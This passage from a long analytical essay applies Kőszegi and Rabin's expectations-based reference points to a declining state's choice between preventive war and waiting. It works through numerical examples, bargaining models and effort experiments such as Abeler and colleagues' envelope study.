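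For a declining state, the equivalent is the lowest chance of victory at which its leaders would fight. In the original example, leaders who cared only about the average position would need a chance of about 52 per cent, while leaders who measured gains and losses from 200 and followed the value function would accept about 48 per cent. If a historian found that a government's minimum had fallen over time, that would be evidence that something had changed, and the historian would not have to decide what a neutral government would have done.

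A government that became more willing to fight as its prospects worsened might have had the same attitude to risk throughout. As the rival grows, waiting becomes less attractive, and this also lowers the chance of victory that leaders need before they will fight. If waiting meant a fall to 140 instead of 150, leaders who cared only about the average outcome would need about a 43 per cent chance of victory to fight. This ten-point drop in the forecast has about twice the effect of the loss frame.

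## 2006 to 2009: expectations replace the status quo as the reference point

Levy complained in 1997 that prospect theory had no theory of the reference point, and historians at the time had to choose reference points by judgement. Kőszegi and Rabin, two economists at Berkeley, later offered a rule. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), they proposed that people measure gains and losses from what they recently expected to have. They applied the idea to risky choices in 2007 and to news about the future in 2009. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), which develops a competing model, still describes theirs as the most prominent one that derives the reference point instead of assuming it.

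If a state expects to keep its position, its reference point under the rule is the status quo. The reference point differs from the status quo when leaders expect a decline.

### Why expectations?

Many experiments had seemed to show that people measure gains and losses from what they currently have. Kőszegi and Rabin replied that the subjects in virtually all of these experiments probably expected to keep what they had, so the results fit either view. Expectations explain some other cases better than the status quo does. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even though the money makes them richer than they were. Someone who expected a painful dental procedure and learns they don't need it feels relief, although what they own hasn't changed. Shopkeepers don't feel a loss when they sell their stock, because they expected to sell it.

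If the same is true of governments, a state can lose relative to its expectations while its power grows, or gain while it declines. A rising state that expected to reach 250 on the index of relative position would be in a loss frame if it learned that it will reach only 220. A declining state would see a gain if it expected to fall to 150 but held at 170.

Kőszegi and Rabin called their assumption extreme. They had little direct evidence for it, and most experiments designed to test it came later. They adopted it mainly because it reconciled existing findings and matched intuition in many examples.

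### How the model works

In the 2007 version, the utility of someone who ends up with wealth w and has reference point r is

u(w|r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

The first term, m(w), is consumption utility, the value of the outcome itself. The second is gain-loss utility, the added pleasure or pain of doing better or worse than the reference point. The function μ shows loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity, as in prospect theory. Because μ depends on differences in consumption utility, losing a paper clip hurts less than losing a $10 bill.

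Kahneman and Tversky's value function depends only on gains and losses. If the function also includes consumption utility, a person can prefer an outcome that disappoints them to a worse one that they had expected.

Expectations are often uncertain, in which case the model compares the actual outcome with each outcome the person thought possible and averages the comparisons, weighting each by the probability the person gave it. Suppose someone expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50. This is a gain of $50 relative to $0 and a loss of $50 relative to $100, and each has a weight of one half. If losses count double, the gain-loss utility is 25 − 50 = −25, so the person is somewhat disappointed even though $50 is the average of what they expected. When the outcome is also uncertain, the average covers every pairing of a possible outcome with a possible expectation.

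### An insurance decision

Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate the model with someone who can either pay $55 for insurance or face an even chance of having to pay $100.

If this person expected to pay nothing, both options look like losses. Diminishing sensitivity then makes the gamble more attractive, so the person turns down the insurance, as prospect theory predicts when the status quo is the reference point. Someone who cared only about the average loss would also turn it down, because the insurance costs $5 more than that.

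Now suppose the person had expected to pay $55 for the insurance. Paying it brings no gain or loss. Gambling brings an even chance of ending up $55 better off or $45 worse off than expected. If losses count double and we ignore diminishing sensitivity, the gain-loss utility of gambling is 27.5 − 45 = −17.5. The $5 that gambling saves on average does not make up for this, so the person insures. The two cases differ only in what the person expected beforehand.

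Someone who had expected to gamble would still gamble. Gambling costs $50 on average, and comparing its two possible outcomes with the two the person expected adds −25, for a total of −75. Paying $55 would feel like a loss compared with paying nothing and like a gain compared with paying $100, the two outcomes the person had thought equally likely. Together, this loss and gain add −32.5 to the $55 payment, for a total of −87.5.

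### Which expectations can people hold?

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people correctly predict both the choices they will face and what they will do. Someone who knows they would back out of a plan therefore cannot expect to carry it out. They make this assumption because a theory that let people expect anything would be no easier to test than one with an unspecified reference point.

They call a plan an *unacclimating personal equilibrium* if people who expected to follow it still want to follow it when the time comes. "Unacclimating" means that a last-minute change of mind comes too late to change people's expectations. In the insurance example, both insuring and gambling qualify, because each is the better choice for someone who expected to choose it.

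When several plans pass, people can presumably choose the one that will leave them best off, called the *preferred personal equilibrium*. Expecting to insure and then insuring is worth −55, while expecting to gamble and then gambling is worth −75, so a person who plans ahead insures.

A *choice-acclimating personal equilibrium* applies when people commit to a decision long before the outcome. Their expectations will have adjusted to the decision by the time the outcome arrives, so they choose the plan that is best after that adjustment. Here they again choose insurance. Kőszegi and Rabin think most insurance decisions are of this kind, but people who insure a rental car or a pair of skis decide shortly before they learn the outcome.

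Kőszegi and Rabin prove that, in the version of their model without diminishing sensitivity, people are more cautious when they can commit early, because a risky plan raises hopes that may later be disappointed. They mention a prisoner for whom a small chance of release makes staying in prison harder to bear. In extreme cases, the model predicts that people will turn down a free chance of a gain to avoid hoping for it.

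### Three expectations for a declining state

The state in the earlier example is at 200 and will fall to 150 if it waits. War offers an even chance of staying at 200 or falling to 95. If we count each point on the index as one unit of consumption utility and add gain-loss utility at equal weight, using the 1992 value function, we can calculate what leaders would choose under each of three prior expectations.

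If they had expected to stay at 200, waiting is worth 150, minus 70.4 for the loss, and war is worth 147.5 on average, minus 67.6 for the possible loss. If they had expected war, they had two outcomes in mind, and waiting is 50 worse than 200 and 55 better than 95. Of the four equally likely pairings of war's actual and expected outcomes, two match, one is a gain of 105, and one is a loss of 105.

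| What leaders had expected | Value of waiting | Value of war | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stay at 200 | 79.6 | 79.9 | Fight, by 0.3 |
| War (200 or 95) | 131.8 | 128.7 | Wait, by 3.1 |
| Decline to 150 | 150.0 | 124.9 | Wait, by 25.1 |

Leaders who are surprised by the decline narrowly prefer to fight, while those who already expected it strongly prefer to wait.

Leaders who had expected war fall in between. They still prefer to wait, but the expectation has removed most of their aversion to fighting. Defeat would be less of a shock because they had allowed for it, and a safe decline would mean giving up the victory they had hoped for. Kőszegi and Rabin call this general pattern an endowment effect for risk. People are less eager to get rid of a risk they expected to face than to avoid taking on the same risk unexpectedly. A government that has expected war for years may therefore be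 more willing to start one.

The first row applies only if leaders were surprised. Neither waiting nor war guarantees 200, so leaders who had understood their situation all along could not have expected it. They must have formed the expectation while they thought they faced a different choice. Kőszegi and Rabin similarly argue that homeowners and investors gamble to recover a loss because they had usually expected to make money. An investor who bought a very risky stock, knowing that it might well fall, should be less inclined to gamble to recover the loss.

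This is relevant to Levy's use of laboratory findings. Most experimental participants do not know in advance what they will be asked to choose, so their choices resemble the first row more than the third. Kőszegi and Rabin warn that such experiments will often underestimate how cautious people are about modest risks they expected. If the same holds for governments, risk-seeking among surprised students is weak evidence of how a cabinet would act after watching its rival grow for a decade.

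### How much surprise does it take?

Leaders may have thought decline possible without being sure of it. In the model, the more likely people thought an outcome was, the more attached they are to it. Kőszegi and Rabin show this with a shopper who thought a pair of shoes might be free but then finds them on sale at an intermediate price. Suppose the shoes themselves are worth $90 to the shopper, losses count twice as much as gains, and gain-loss utility has the same weight as consumption utility. The shopper will then pay at most $75 if they had thought there was a 50% chance of getting the shoes free, and close to $90 if they had been almost certain of it.

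For the declining state, a little foresight is enough to prevent war. Suppose its leaders had thought they would either stay at 200 or fall to 150. They would fight only if they had put the probability of staying at 200 at about 99 per cent or more, so if they had allowed even a 5 per cent chance of decline, they would wait.

The figure is so high because the surprised state barely prefers war. If a bad war led to 100 instead of 95, war and waiting would have the same average result, and surprised leaders would prefer war by 5.6. Leaders would then fight if they had thought they were at least 78 per cent likely to stay at 200. A government that had put the chance of decline at one in four would still accept the decline.

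Other small changes could also reverse war's 0.3 advantage in the table. War is better by about 2.8 in gain-loss utility, but waiting is better by 2.5 in consumption utility. The surprised state would wait if a bad war led to 94 instead of 95, or if losses counted only twice as much as gains instead of 2.25 times. The loss-aversion multiplier cancelled out when the calculation contained only losses, but it now determines how heavily the loss weighs against the better average result of waiting.

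Expectations can also be so spread out that they hardly affect the decision, because a modest extra gamble is then unlikely to make the difference between a good result and a disappointing one. In one of the 2007 examples, a person with about $1 million would pay $48 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100. The same person would pay less than $9 if they already faced an unavoidable risk of up to about $100 either way, and about 56 cents if that risk were up to $1,000. Leaders who had expected almost anything to happen might treat a limited risk much as Fearon's risk-neutral states do, but a major war is rarely small compared with the other uncertainties a government faces.

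### Planning for war and planning to wait

Leaders who have foreseen the decline must form a plan, and they can expect to follow it only if they would carry it out. The next table applies the three equilibrium concepts to the original war and to two less dangerous ones. Each war offers an even chance of staying at 200, and waiting still leads to 150.

| Result if war goes badly | Average result of war | Plans leaders would carry out | Best of these plans | Choice if they commit early |
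|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 147.5 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 100 | 150 | Wait or fight | Wait | Wait |
| 120 | 160 | Fight | Fight | Wait |

In the first case, leaders who expected to fight would prefer to wait when the moment came, so they could not rationally have expected war.

In the second case, a government that fully expects war will fight, and one that fully expects decline will accept it, even though their circumstances are identical. Planning to wait is worth 150, compared with 132 for planning to fight. But leaders will adopt the better plan only if they can choose their expectations freely. A cabinet that has inherited war plans and a public prepared for war may be unable to do so.

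On average, the third war yields 10 points more than waiting. Leaders who expected to wait would change their minds at the last moment, because fighting would then be worth 153 to them and waiting 150. Since they know this, they expect war from the start. That raises their hopes of keeping 200 and makes defeat more painful, so war is worth only 145 to them. They would have been better off if they could have ruled out war early and got used to the idea of waiting.

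The right concept for a declining state depends on timing. A decline that takes fifteen years gives leaders time to get used to having accepted it, which suggests the concept in the last column. A war may be decided within weeks, and leaders' earlier expectations would then still affect how they felt about the result. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their theory does not specify how long new beliefs take to enter the reference point. They think the appropriate concept will often be intuitively clear, but it is not clear in a choice between a quick war and a slow decline.

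A historian also could not identify a government's psychology from its choices alone. In *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016) found that choice-acclimating behaviour is strongly connected to theories based on quite different intuitions, including rank-dependent utility, in which the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possibilities. A government that prefers a safe decline to a risky war may have adjusted its expectations, or it may give extra weight to the worst case.

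### Why beliefs have to lag

Kőszegi and Rabin base the reference point on recent beliefs instead of current ones, so a certain loss can still reduce gain-loss utility. If the reference point were current beliefs, leaders would measure from 150 as soon as they learned that their state would fall to 150, and the decline would not count as a loss.

Their example is someone who has long expected to receive $100 and learns five minutes beforehand that the money is not coming. This person believes the news at once, but feelings take longer to adjust than beliefs, so five minutes later they still feel the missing $100 as a loss. A forecast can count as a loss only after a person believes it and before their feelings have adjusted.

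Kőszegi and Rabin define the relevant beliefs as those a person held between first focusing on a decision and shortly before its outcome, so the reference point depends on when the person began thinking about the decision. Someone who has thought about buying shoes for weeks enters the shop with expectations about the price, while someone who has just noticed the shoes in the window does not. Similarly, a general staff that has planned for years around a strong position may be shocked by a new estimate of the rival's growth. A newly elected leader who first considers the matter when reading that estimate may have no earlier expectation to compare it with.

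The lag solves the problem for outcomes that arrive quickly, but it does not help much with a decline that is years away. In the 2006 and 2007 models, people feel gains and losses only when the outcome occurs. By the time the state reaches 150, its leaders will have expected 150 for years, so they will feel no loss. Rational leaders would foresee this, so the surprise they feel today would give them no reason to gamble.

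Kőszegi and Rabin note evidence that people underestimate how quickly their reference point will adjust, and so give too much weight to gains and losses when deciding. A government might therefore go to war to avoid a humiliation that it would have stopped feeling within a few years. A distant decline could plausibly count as a loss in this way, but this explanation relies on a mistake that the formal model leaves out.

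### When the news itself is the loss

In the model in Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (2009), people feel gains and losses whenever their beliefs about the future change. A person who learns today that they will be poorer in ten years suffers a loss today, without making any mistake.

The model measures the change by comparing old and new beliefs in order, from the worst possibilities to the best. Suppose leaders were certain of 200 and now expect an even chance of 200 or 95. The better half of their prospects is unchanged, and the worse half has fallen by 105. The model then multiplies the resulting gain-loss utility by a weight, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, that is larger for outcomes closer in time. If γ is 1, news about the future hurts as much as the event would, and if it is 0, the model reduces to the earlier ones, in which only the event matters.

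We can apply this to the declining state by dividing time into two periods. In the first, leaders who were certain of staying at 200 learn of the decline and decide what to do. In the second, the state reaches its new position. If they wait, the bad news lowers their payoff by 70.4γ in the first period, but they feel no further loss in the second because they have adjusted by then. Waiting is therefore worth 150 − 70.4γ.

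If the war is quick enough for them to learn its result in the first period, it is worth 147.5 − 67.6γ. They fight only if γ is greater than about 0.9, so news of a distant decline would have to hurt almost as much as the decline itself. Kőszegi and Rabin had little evidence on the size of γ, but they guessed that it drops steeply at first as the event gets further away and then levels off. Bad news about tomorrow may be much less painful than bad news about today, while news about 117 days from now feels much like news about 116 days from now. If Kőszegi and Rabin are right, γ is unlikely to be near 0.9 for a decline that is years away. But any γ above zero would be enough to make them fight the war whose bad outcome is 100, which has the same average result as waiting.

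If the result of the war comes only in the second period, leaders wait whatever the value of γ. They feel the bad news when they decide to fight, and their expectations then adjust to the prospect of war. When they learn how the war ended, they are pleased or disappointed relative to those new expectations, which lowers their utility by a further 18.8 on average. The same is true of the less dangerous war. In this model, a surprise decline therefore leads to war mainly when leaders expect a quick result.

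Leaders also have to act soon after the news. Their old beliefs still influence decisions in the period when the news arrives, but by the next period they have fully absorbed it. Leaders who postponed the decision, and meanwhile expected to accept the decline, would be in the third row of the earlier table and prefer to wait by 25.1. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that this all-or-nothing adjustment is a simplification, and suggest that when periods are very short the reference point should be a weighted average of past beliefs. They do not say how long a period is. Levy's evidence that people adjust to losses more slowly than to gains suggests that the interval after bad news could be long, but the 2009 model does not distinguish between adjusting to losses and adjusting to gains.

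### Bad news in small pieces

Leaders often learn about a decline from a series of reports. Duraj and He (2019), in *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News*, extended the 2009 model to the timing of news, assuming that doubling the size of a piece of bad news less than doubles its effect. They found that people are worse off receiving bad news gradually than all at once. With the 1992 value function, one report that lowers the forecast from 200 to 150 produces a loss of 70.4. Five reports that each lower it by 10 produce a total loss of 85.3, because each report starts again at the steepest part of the curve.

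Bad news that arrives gradually causes a greater total sense of loss than a single report, but it gives leaders less reason to gamble. Suppose leaders adjust their expectations to each report before the next arrives, and news counts at full weight. When the last report lowers the forecast from 160 to 150, they judge outcomes against 160. Waiting is then a small loss, and even a quick war is worse than waiting by about 17. They would not have fought at any earlier stage either, because waiting still promised a better position. Leaders who received the same information in a single report would have fought, preferring war to waiting by 0.3.

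This resembles Powell's result that a sudden shift in power causes war when a gradual one does not, but it has a different cause. Powell's states respond to how fast power shifts, whereas what matters here is how suddenly a government learns of the shift. Either can happen without the other. A government that suddenly discovers it has been declining slowly for years should be more inclined to gamble because of the surprise. The commitment problem could cause war even if a government has long known that its rival will soon acquire a decisive weapon.

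A surprised government can also delay adjusting, rather than go to war or accept its decline immediately. In the 2009 paper, Kőszegi and Rabin study someone who learns that they are slightly poorer than they thought and must decide when to spend less. Cutting today's spending hurts more than cutting planned spending, so the person spends as before and takes the whole loss out of later spending. Only a larger shock leads them to cut both. By analogy, leaders who get moderately bad news might keep all of the state's existing commitments and leave their successors to reduce them. That would look like a refusal to accept decline, but it would not make the leaders more willing to fight.

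### Very large stakes

Expectations matter less as the stakes grow. In the 2007 paper, Kőszegi and Rabin show that, under certain conditions, the reference point has little effect on how people value very risky gambles. Gain-loss utility flattens far from the reference point, so when most possible outcomes are far from it, moving it slightly makes hardly any difference.

Kőszegi and Rabin give an example of someone with about $1 million. When the gamble is an even chance of winning or losing $100, expectations can reverse the person's attitude to risk. Someone who commits early would pay $71 to avoid the gamble, while someone who had expected to come out $100 ahead would want $33 more than its average value to give it up. When the gamble is an even chance of winning or losing $500,000, the person would pay between about $128,000 and $139,000 to avoid it, whatever they had expected. Consumption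 utility accounts for nearly all of this caution, because losing half a million dollars does more harm than winning the same amount does good. Kőszegi and Rabin chose the formulas to make gain-loss utility dominate at small stakes and consumption utility at large ones, so the example does not establish the stakes at which the change occurs.

The same thing happens to the declining state if we multiply every position by ten. Waiting then leads to 1,500, and war leads to either 2,000 or 950. Waiting's advantage in consumption utility grows tenfold, from 2.5 to 25, but war's advantage in gain-loss utility grows only about 7.6 times, from 2.8 to 21, because of diminishing sensitivity. Waiting now has the higher total utility by about 4, so the state waits even if its leaders had been certain of staying at 2,000.

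The stakes in a decision for major war are presumably as large as any that leaders face. If so, their earlier expectations may matter little compared with the consequences of victory, defeat or decline. Reference points would have more influence over smaller decisions, such as whether to send troops to a disputed border or refuse a minor concession, though these can still lead to war if the other side responds.

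Large stakes can favour taking a gamble. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone whose reference level of water is a quart below what they need to survive. Despite loss aversion, this person would be much happier to gain a quart than unhappy to lose one, because the extra quart would save their life. A state that could not survive at 150 might likewise gamble on keeping 200, even if its leaders had expected the decline for years. Consumption utility would explain this desperate decision without a loss frame.

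The model gives no way to determine which wars count as large. Measuring the same state's position in tenths of a point would also turn 200, 150 and 95 into 2,000, 1,500 and 950, and the unchanged formula would then predict peace instead of war. Kőszegi and Rabin note that the relative scale of the two kinds of utility is a substantive assumption. For money, researchers can estimate it from people's choices over small and large sums. O'Neill's objection applies fully here because the prediction for a surprised state depends on a comparable scale for national power, and nobody has one.

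## 2006 to 2021: what a declining state will accept in bargaining

So far, the state at 200 could only wait and fall to 150, or fight a war that was equally likely to leave it at 200 or 95. But a rival that also wants to avoid war could offer it more than 150. Whether the two sides can settle depends partly on the lowest guaranteed position the declining state would accept instead of fighting, which we can call its minimum settlement.

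### The price of peace

If we count only gains and losses, using the 1992 value function, leaders who measure from 200 find the war as bad as a certain fall to about 152.2, so that is the least they would accept to avoid fighting. Facing the same war, risk-neutral leaders would accept 147.5, its average result, and leaders who already expect 150 would accept about 136.2. A credible offer of 153 would therefore keep all three governments from fighting, including the one that measures from 200 and so sees the offer as a loss.

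The least a loss-framed state will accept depends on the formula. Adding consumption utility at equal weight lowers it to about 150.1, while adding probability weighting raises it to about 157.2, so 153 would no longer be enough. With either change, the loss-framed state still asks for more than the risk-neutral one.

If every point one state loses goes to the other, and fighting would reduce the rival's payoff by the equivalent of 10 points, a risk-neutral rival would let the declining state keep up to 157.5 to avoid war. The range of deals both sides would accept is then 10 points wide if the declining state is risk-neutral, but only about 5.3 if it measures gains and losses from 200. If war reduced the rival's payoff by just 4 points, the rival would offer at most 151.5, and the loss-framed state would fight. Trager (2024) points out in *A Preference for War* that the general preference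 for peace in the bargaining model holds only if neither side is risk-loving.

Leaders in a loss frame can also get better terms. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), as in one version of Powell's model, the rising state offers just enough to make the declining state indifferent between peace and war. If it knew the least the declining state would accept, it would therefore offer 152.2 to leaders in a loss frame and 147.5 to neutral ones. But if it misjudges which kind of leaders it faces, it may offer 148 to a government that will fight if offered less than 152.2.

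### Threats by a declining state

A declining state can also threaten war in the hope that its rival will give way. Carlson and Dacey (2006), in *Sequential Analysis of Deterrence Games with a Declining Status Quo*, studied this choice in a standard model of deterrence. Carlson and Dacey (2009), in *The assassin and the donor as third players*, set out the moves. A challenger accepts the status quo or makes a threat. The defender then gives in to the threat or resists, and if the defender resists, the challenger goes to war or backs down.

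A challenger that would escalate should make the threat if it thinks the chance of resistance is below

(value of the defender giving in − value of the status quo) ÷ (value of the defender giving in − value of war)

A worse status quo raises this threshold. Suppose a risk-neutral challenger values the defender giving in at 10, war at −10 and the status quo at 0. It will accept up to a 50 per cent chance of resistance. If the value of the status quo falls to −4, the challenger will accept up to 70 per cent. Decline thus makes threats more attractive even if the leaders' attitude to risk does not change.

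In the 2006 model, the challenger does not know the defender's preferences. Carlson and Dacey compared what it would do under expected utility theory and under prospect theory as the status quo declined, to test two common claims in international relations. *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (2008) summarizes these claims as a single intuition that loss-averse leaders act cautiously when the sure outcome is acceptable and take risks when it is not. Carlson and Dacey report in their abstract that the claims are false under some conditions. The challenger's choice also depends on how the value of the status quo compares with the game's other major payoffs.

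The 1992 value function can illustrate why. In the table, a challenger measures gains and losses from its old position of 0. Its status quo has fallen to −4, and war would leave it at −10. The percentages, calculated without probability weighting, are the highest chance of resistance at which the challenger would still make a threat.

| Challenger's position if the defender gives in | Risk-neutral challenger | Challenger with the 1992 value function |
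|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 45% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 70% | 62% |

If a successful threat would only restore the old position, every outcome is at or below the reference point, and under prospect theory the challenger is bolder. If success would bring a large gain, loss aversion makes the challenger more cautious than a risk-neutral one, because it gives more weight to the possible loss from war than to the possible gain. The status quo is equally bad in all three rows, so a historian who knew only that leaders saw their decline as a loss could not say whether that made them more willing to make threats.

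In *Sequential Decision Analysis of the Traditional Deterrence Game*, Carlson and Dacey fixed the value of the status quo at zero and found that the two theories could still lead a challenger to opposite choices. *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* adds that very small changes in the value of the status quo can decide whether the challenger makes a threat. This makes the theory hard to apply to real governments, because historians can't measure how leaders valued the status quo that precisely.

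### Which reference point each side uses

*Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* (Butler 2007) added prospect theory to Fearon's bargaining model and compared four types of reference point: power-based, equity, variants of the status quo, and an extreme "I-want-it-all" type. How a side bargained depended on both its own type of reference point and the other side's. The main result in the abstract is that bargaining can fail even when both sides have complete and perfect information.

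We can compare reference points by calculating the least the declining state would accept under each one instead of going to war. Suppose the two states divide 400 points. A reference point based on power might be 147.5, the average result of war. One based on an equal split would be 200, which is also the status quo. A government that wants everything would use 400.

| Declining state measures from | Price of peace |
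|---|---|
| 147.5 (average result of war) | 135.3 |
| 150 (expected decline) | 136.2 |
| 175 | 145.1 |
| 200 (status quo or equal split) | 152.2 |
| 250 (former position) | 149.2 |
| 400 (everything) | 148.2 |

The price is highest when the reference point is 200, the best result the war could bring. At higher reference points, it falls back towards the risk-neutral price of 147.5, because the value curve is nearly straight so far below the reference point. Leaders with the most extravagant claims are therefore easier to satisfy in this example than leaders who want to keep what they have. The low prices in the first two rows come from loss aversion, because in those cases war could leave the state either above or below its reference point.

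The rival has a reference point too. If that were the best result it could get in the war, the rival would also want about 4.7 points more than its average result. The two sides could then agree only if the rival would lose at least about 9.5 points by fighting.

*Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining* (Maresca 2025) examines a similar clash in which each side feels entitled to the whole prize. Loss aversion alone can narrow the range of possible agreements but not eliminate it. Diminishing sensitivity or probability weighting can eliminate it if the cost of war is low enough. With moderate amounts of all three, and a war cost of 0.1 for each side, no agreement is possible when each side's chance of winning is between about one-third and two-thirds. Maresca acknowledges that ordinary risk-seeking preferences could produce similar results in this simple version of the model.

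His remedy is to change the reference points. This would help with a declining state if its leaders came to treat 150 as normal, because the minimum they would accept would fall by 16 points. But persuading them to give up a claim to the whole 400 and measure from 200 would raise that minimum by 4 points.

### When one side expects to gain and the other to lose

In her doctoral dissertation, *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining*, Movsisyan (2021) lets the bargaining itself determine each side's attitude to risk and the future. She starts from Fearon's 1996 model, in which two states bargain over territory that is also a source of power, so each concession strengthens the challenger's next demand. The defender in that model can rationally avoid war by making small concessions until it has almost nothing left. Movsisyan finds this implausible because real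 governments fight over far smaller losses.

She measures gains and losses from the current division of territory and makes two changes. First, the challenger, which expects to gain, becomes cautious, while the defender, which expects to lose, becomes willing to take risks. The defender's reaction is stronger. Second, the defender discounts the future less, in line with experiments in which people discounted future gains more than future losses. She presents these as rational responses to the balance of power and leaves out probability weighting and individual differences in framing.

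The first change mostly moves the range of possible deals. In one of her examples, two risk-neutral states could agree to give the challenger between 0.5 and 0.6 of the territory. If the challenger becomes cautious and the defender risk-seeking, the range becomes 0.25 to about 0.37, because the challenger will accept less and the defender will concede less. If only the defender had changed, the challenger would have insisted on at least 0.5, and no deal would have been possible.

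In our example, too, a rival that used the 1992 value function and measured from its own present position of 200 would let the declining state keep up to about 171.7, compared with 157.5 for a risk-neutral rival. A loss frame on one side therefore need not make war likely if the other side sees its expected rise as a gain it could lose by fighting. In Movsisyan's model, bargaining is at risk when the defender's extra dissatisfaction exceeds the challenger's extra satisfaction by more than (1 − δ) times the combined costs of war, where δ is the weight each side gives to the next period. With δ at 0.9 and a war cost of 0.1 for each side, the margin is only 0.02.

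To study the second change, Movsisyan simulated many combinations of discount factors, always making the defender more patient. When war cost each side 0.1, her condition for peace held in 12.1 per cent of combinations if the challenger had a 0.6 chance of winning, and in 10.6 per cent if it had a 0.7 chance. Raising the cost to 1, the value of all the territory for one period, increased these shares to 49.4 and 46.4 per cent. They are shares of a grid that weights every pair of discount factors equally, including pairs in which one side gives the future almost no weight and the other hardly discounts it, and should not be read as probabilities of war.

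A more basic problem with the simulation is that her inequality uses the defender's discount factor to value what the challenger would win in a war, which makes war look much more attractive to an impatient challenger than it is. Suppose a concession would not change the balance of power, the challenger has a 0.6 chance of winning, war costs each side 0.1, and the discount factors are 0.5 for the challenger and 0.8 for the defender. A permanent 0.6–0.4 split is worth 1.2 to the challenger and 2 to the defender, compared with 1.1 and 1.9 from war, so both prefer peace. Yet her condition for peace would require a war cost of at least about 2.6.

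If we use the challenger's own discount factor and treat both sides as risk-neutral, the same argument guarantees peace whenever

(δ_D − δ_C) × (p − x) < c × [(1 − δ_C)² + (1 − δ_D)²]

Here δ_D and δ_C are the defender's and challenger's discount factors, x is the share the challenger is offered, p is its chance of winning once it has that share, and c is each side's cost of war. The guarantee can fail only if the defender is more patient than the challenger and the challenger's chance of winning would exceed its share of the territory. For example, it fails if the defender's discount factor is 0.9 and the challenger's is 0.5, the challenger would hold half the territory but have a 0.8 chance of winning, and war costs each side 0.1. War is then possible but not certain.

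Movsisyan's central idea therefore holds in a narrower form. Bargaining can break down when a patient defender worries about permanently giving up power and an impatient challenger wants a larger concession now. She cites a 2011 model by Chadefaux in which bargaining also breaks down because the rising state values the future less than the declining one. But her percentages do not show how often bargaining would break down this way.

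### Whether the rival can pay

Movsisyan also answers Powell's point that even risk-seeking states would do better to draw lots than to fight. She argues that a state facing a loss is objecting to bad odds rather than showing a general liking for gambles, so it would refuse to draw lots at the same odds.

Her reply works only if leaders value resistance for its own sake or think that fighting might improve the odds. If they care only about results, a lottery that yields 200 or 100 is better than a war that yields 200 or 95, whatever their reference point. And if fighting could improve the odds, the original odds did not fully describe the war, which is hard to reconcile with her assumption of complete information.

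A more practical obstacle to both lotteries and ordinary agreements is that the rising state may not honour them. A declining state in a loss frame demands more to keep the peace, and whether the rising state can meet that demand depends on its ability to commit. The table shows what three declining states would do, depending on the position the rising state can credibly guarantee them.

| Guaranteed position | Measures from 200 | Risk-neutral | Already expects 150 |
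|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | Peace | Peace | Peace |
| 150 | War | Peace | Peace |
| 145 | War | War | Peace |
| 135 | War | War | War |

As in the first section, the loss frame changes the decision only when the guarantee is between 147.5 and 152.2. At 155 it does not cause a war, and at 135 the commitment problem is severe enough to cause one without it. If leaders' reference point is 200, a war at 150 would have two causes, since either a willingness to accept less or a more credible promise could have prevented it.

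If leaders gradually get used to their decline, the minimum they will accept could fall from 152.2 towards 136.2 even if their chances in a war stay the same. A rival that promised 153 would then be tempted to offer less, because the declining state would no longer fight over the difference. Leaders who foresee this have reason to distrust the promise while their reference point is still 200. They might instead accept a concession that the rival makes at once and cannot easily reverse, such as dismantling a fortress, if it is worth the 2.2 points between 150 and their minimum.

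## 2008 to 2026: experiments on whether expectations set the reference point

To directly test Kőszegi and Rabin's claim that expectations set the reference point, an experiment has to change what people expect without changing what they have. If people then behave differently, the status quo cannot be their only reference point. Most tests have measured either how long people work at a dull task or whether they will swap one small item for another.

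### Working towards an expected payment

In *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2011), Abeler, Falk and colleagues paid students in Bonn to count the zeros in tables of 150 zeros and ones, a task the researchers chose because it was boring and pointless. Each student worked alone for up to an hour, could stop at any time, and earned 20 cents per correct table. Before starting, the student picked one of two sealed envelopes, which stayed closed until the student stopped working. One held a card awarding the student's earnings, and the other awarded a fixed payment instead. The fixed payment was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60.

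Someone who measures from the status quo should ignore the fixed payment, because working longer changes neither its size nor the chance of getting it. Someone who measures from expectations should try to earn about as much as the fixed payment. If that payment is €7, a student who stops at €5 risks being disappointed to get only the €5, so has a reason to keep counting. Beyond €7, the fixed payment becomes the disappointing result, and earning more makes the possible disappointment larger. If losses count twice as much as gains, and gain-loss utility has the same weight as consumption utility, counting one more table is worth 15 cents to a student below the fixed payment and only 5 cents to a student above it.

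On average, students stopped at €7.37 when the fixed payment was €3 and at €9.22 when it was €7. In the €3 group, 15 per cent stopped at exactly €3, compared with 1.7 per cent of the €7 group. In the €7 group, 16.7 per cent stopped at exactly €7, compared with 3.3 per cent of the €3 group.

Abeler and colleagues also tested whether students stopped at these amounts only because the numbers were in front of them. They changed the cards to "5 euros plus acquired earnings" and "8 euros", and cut the show-up fee by €5 to compensate. The number 3 no longer appeared, but 13.3 per cent of students still stopped at €3, where the two envelopes would pay the same. In another version the number stayed, but the €3 was a possible bonus on top of earnings. Stopping at €3 then no longer prevented disappointment, and only 3.3 per cent of students stopped there.

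Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 318 people in 2016 and found an effect about a third as large, which could have been due to chance. In *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?* (2018), Heffetz also pointed out a flaw in the design. The students did not know that the size of their fixed payment was random, so they may have taken it as a hint about how much work was appropriate.

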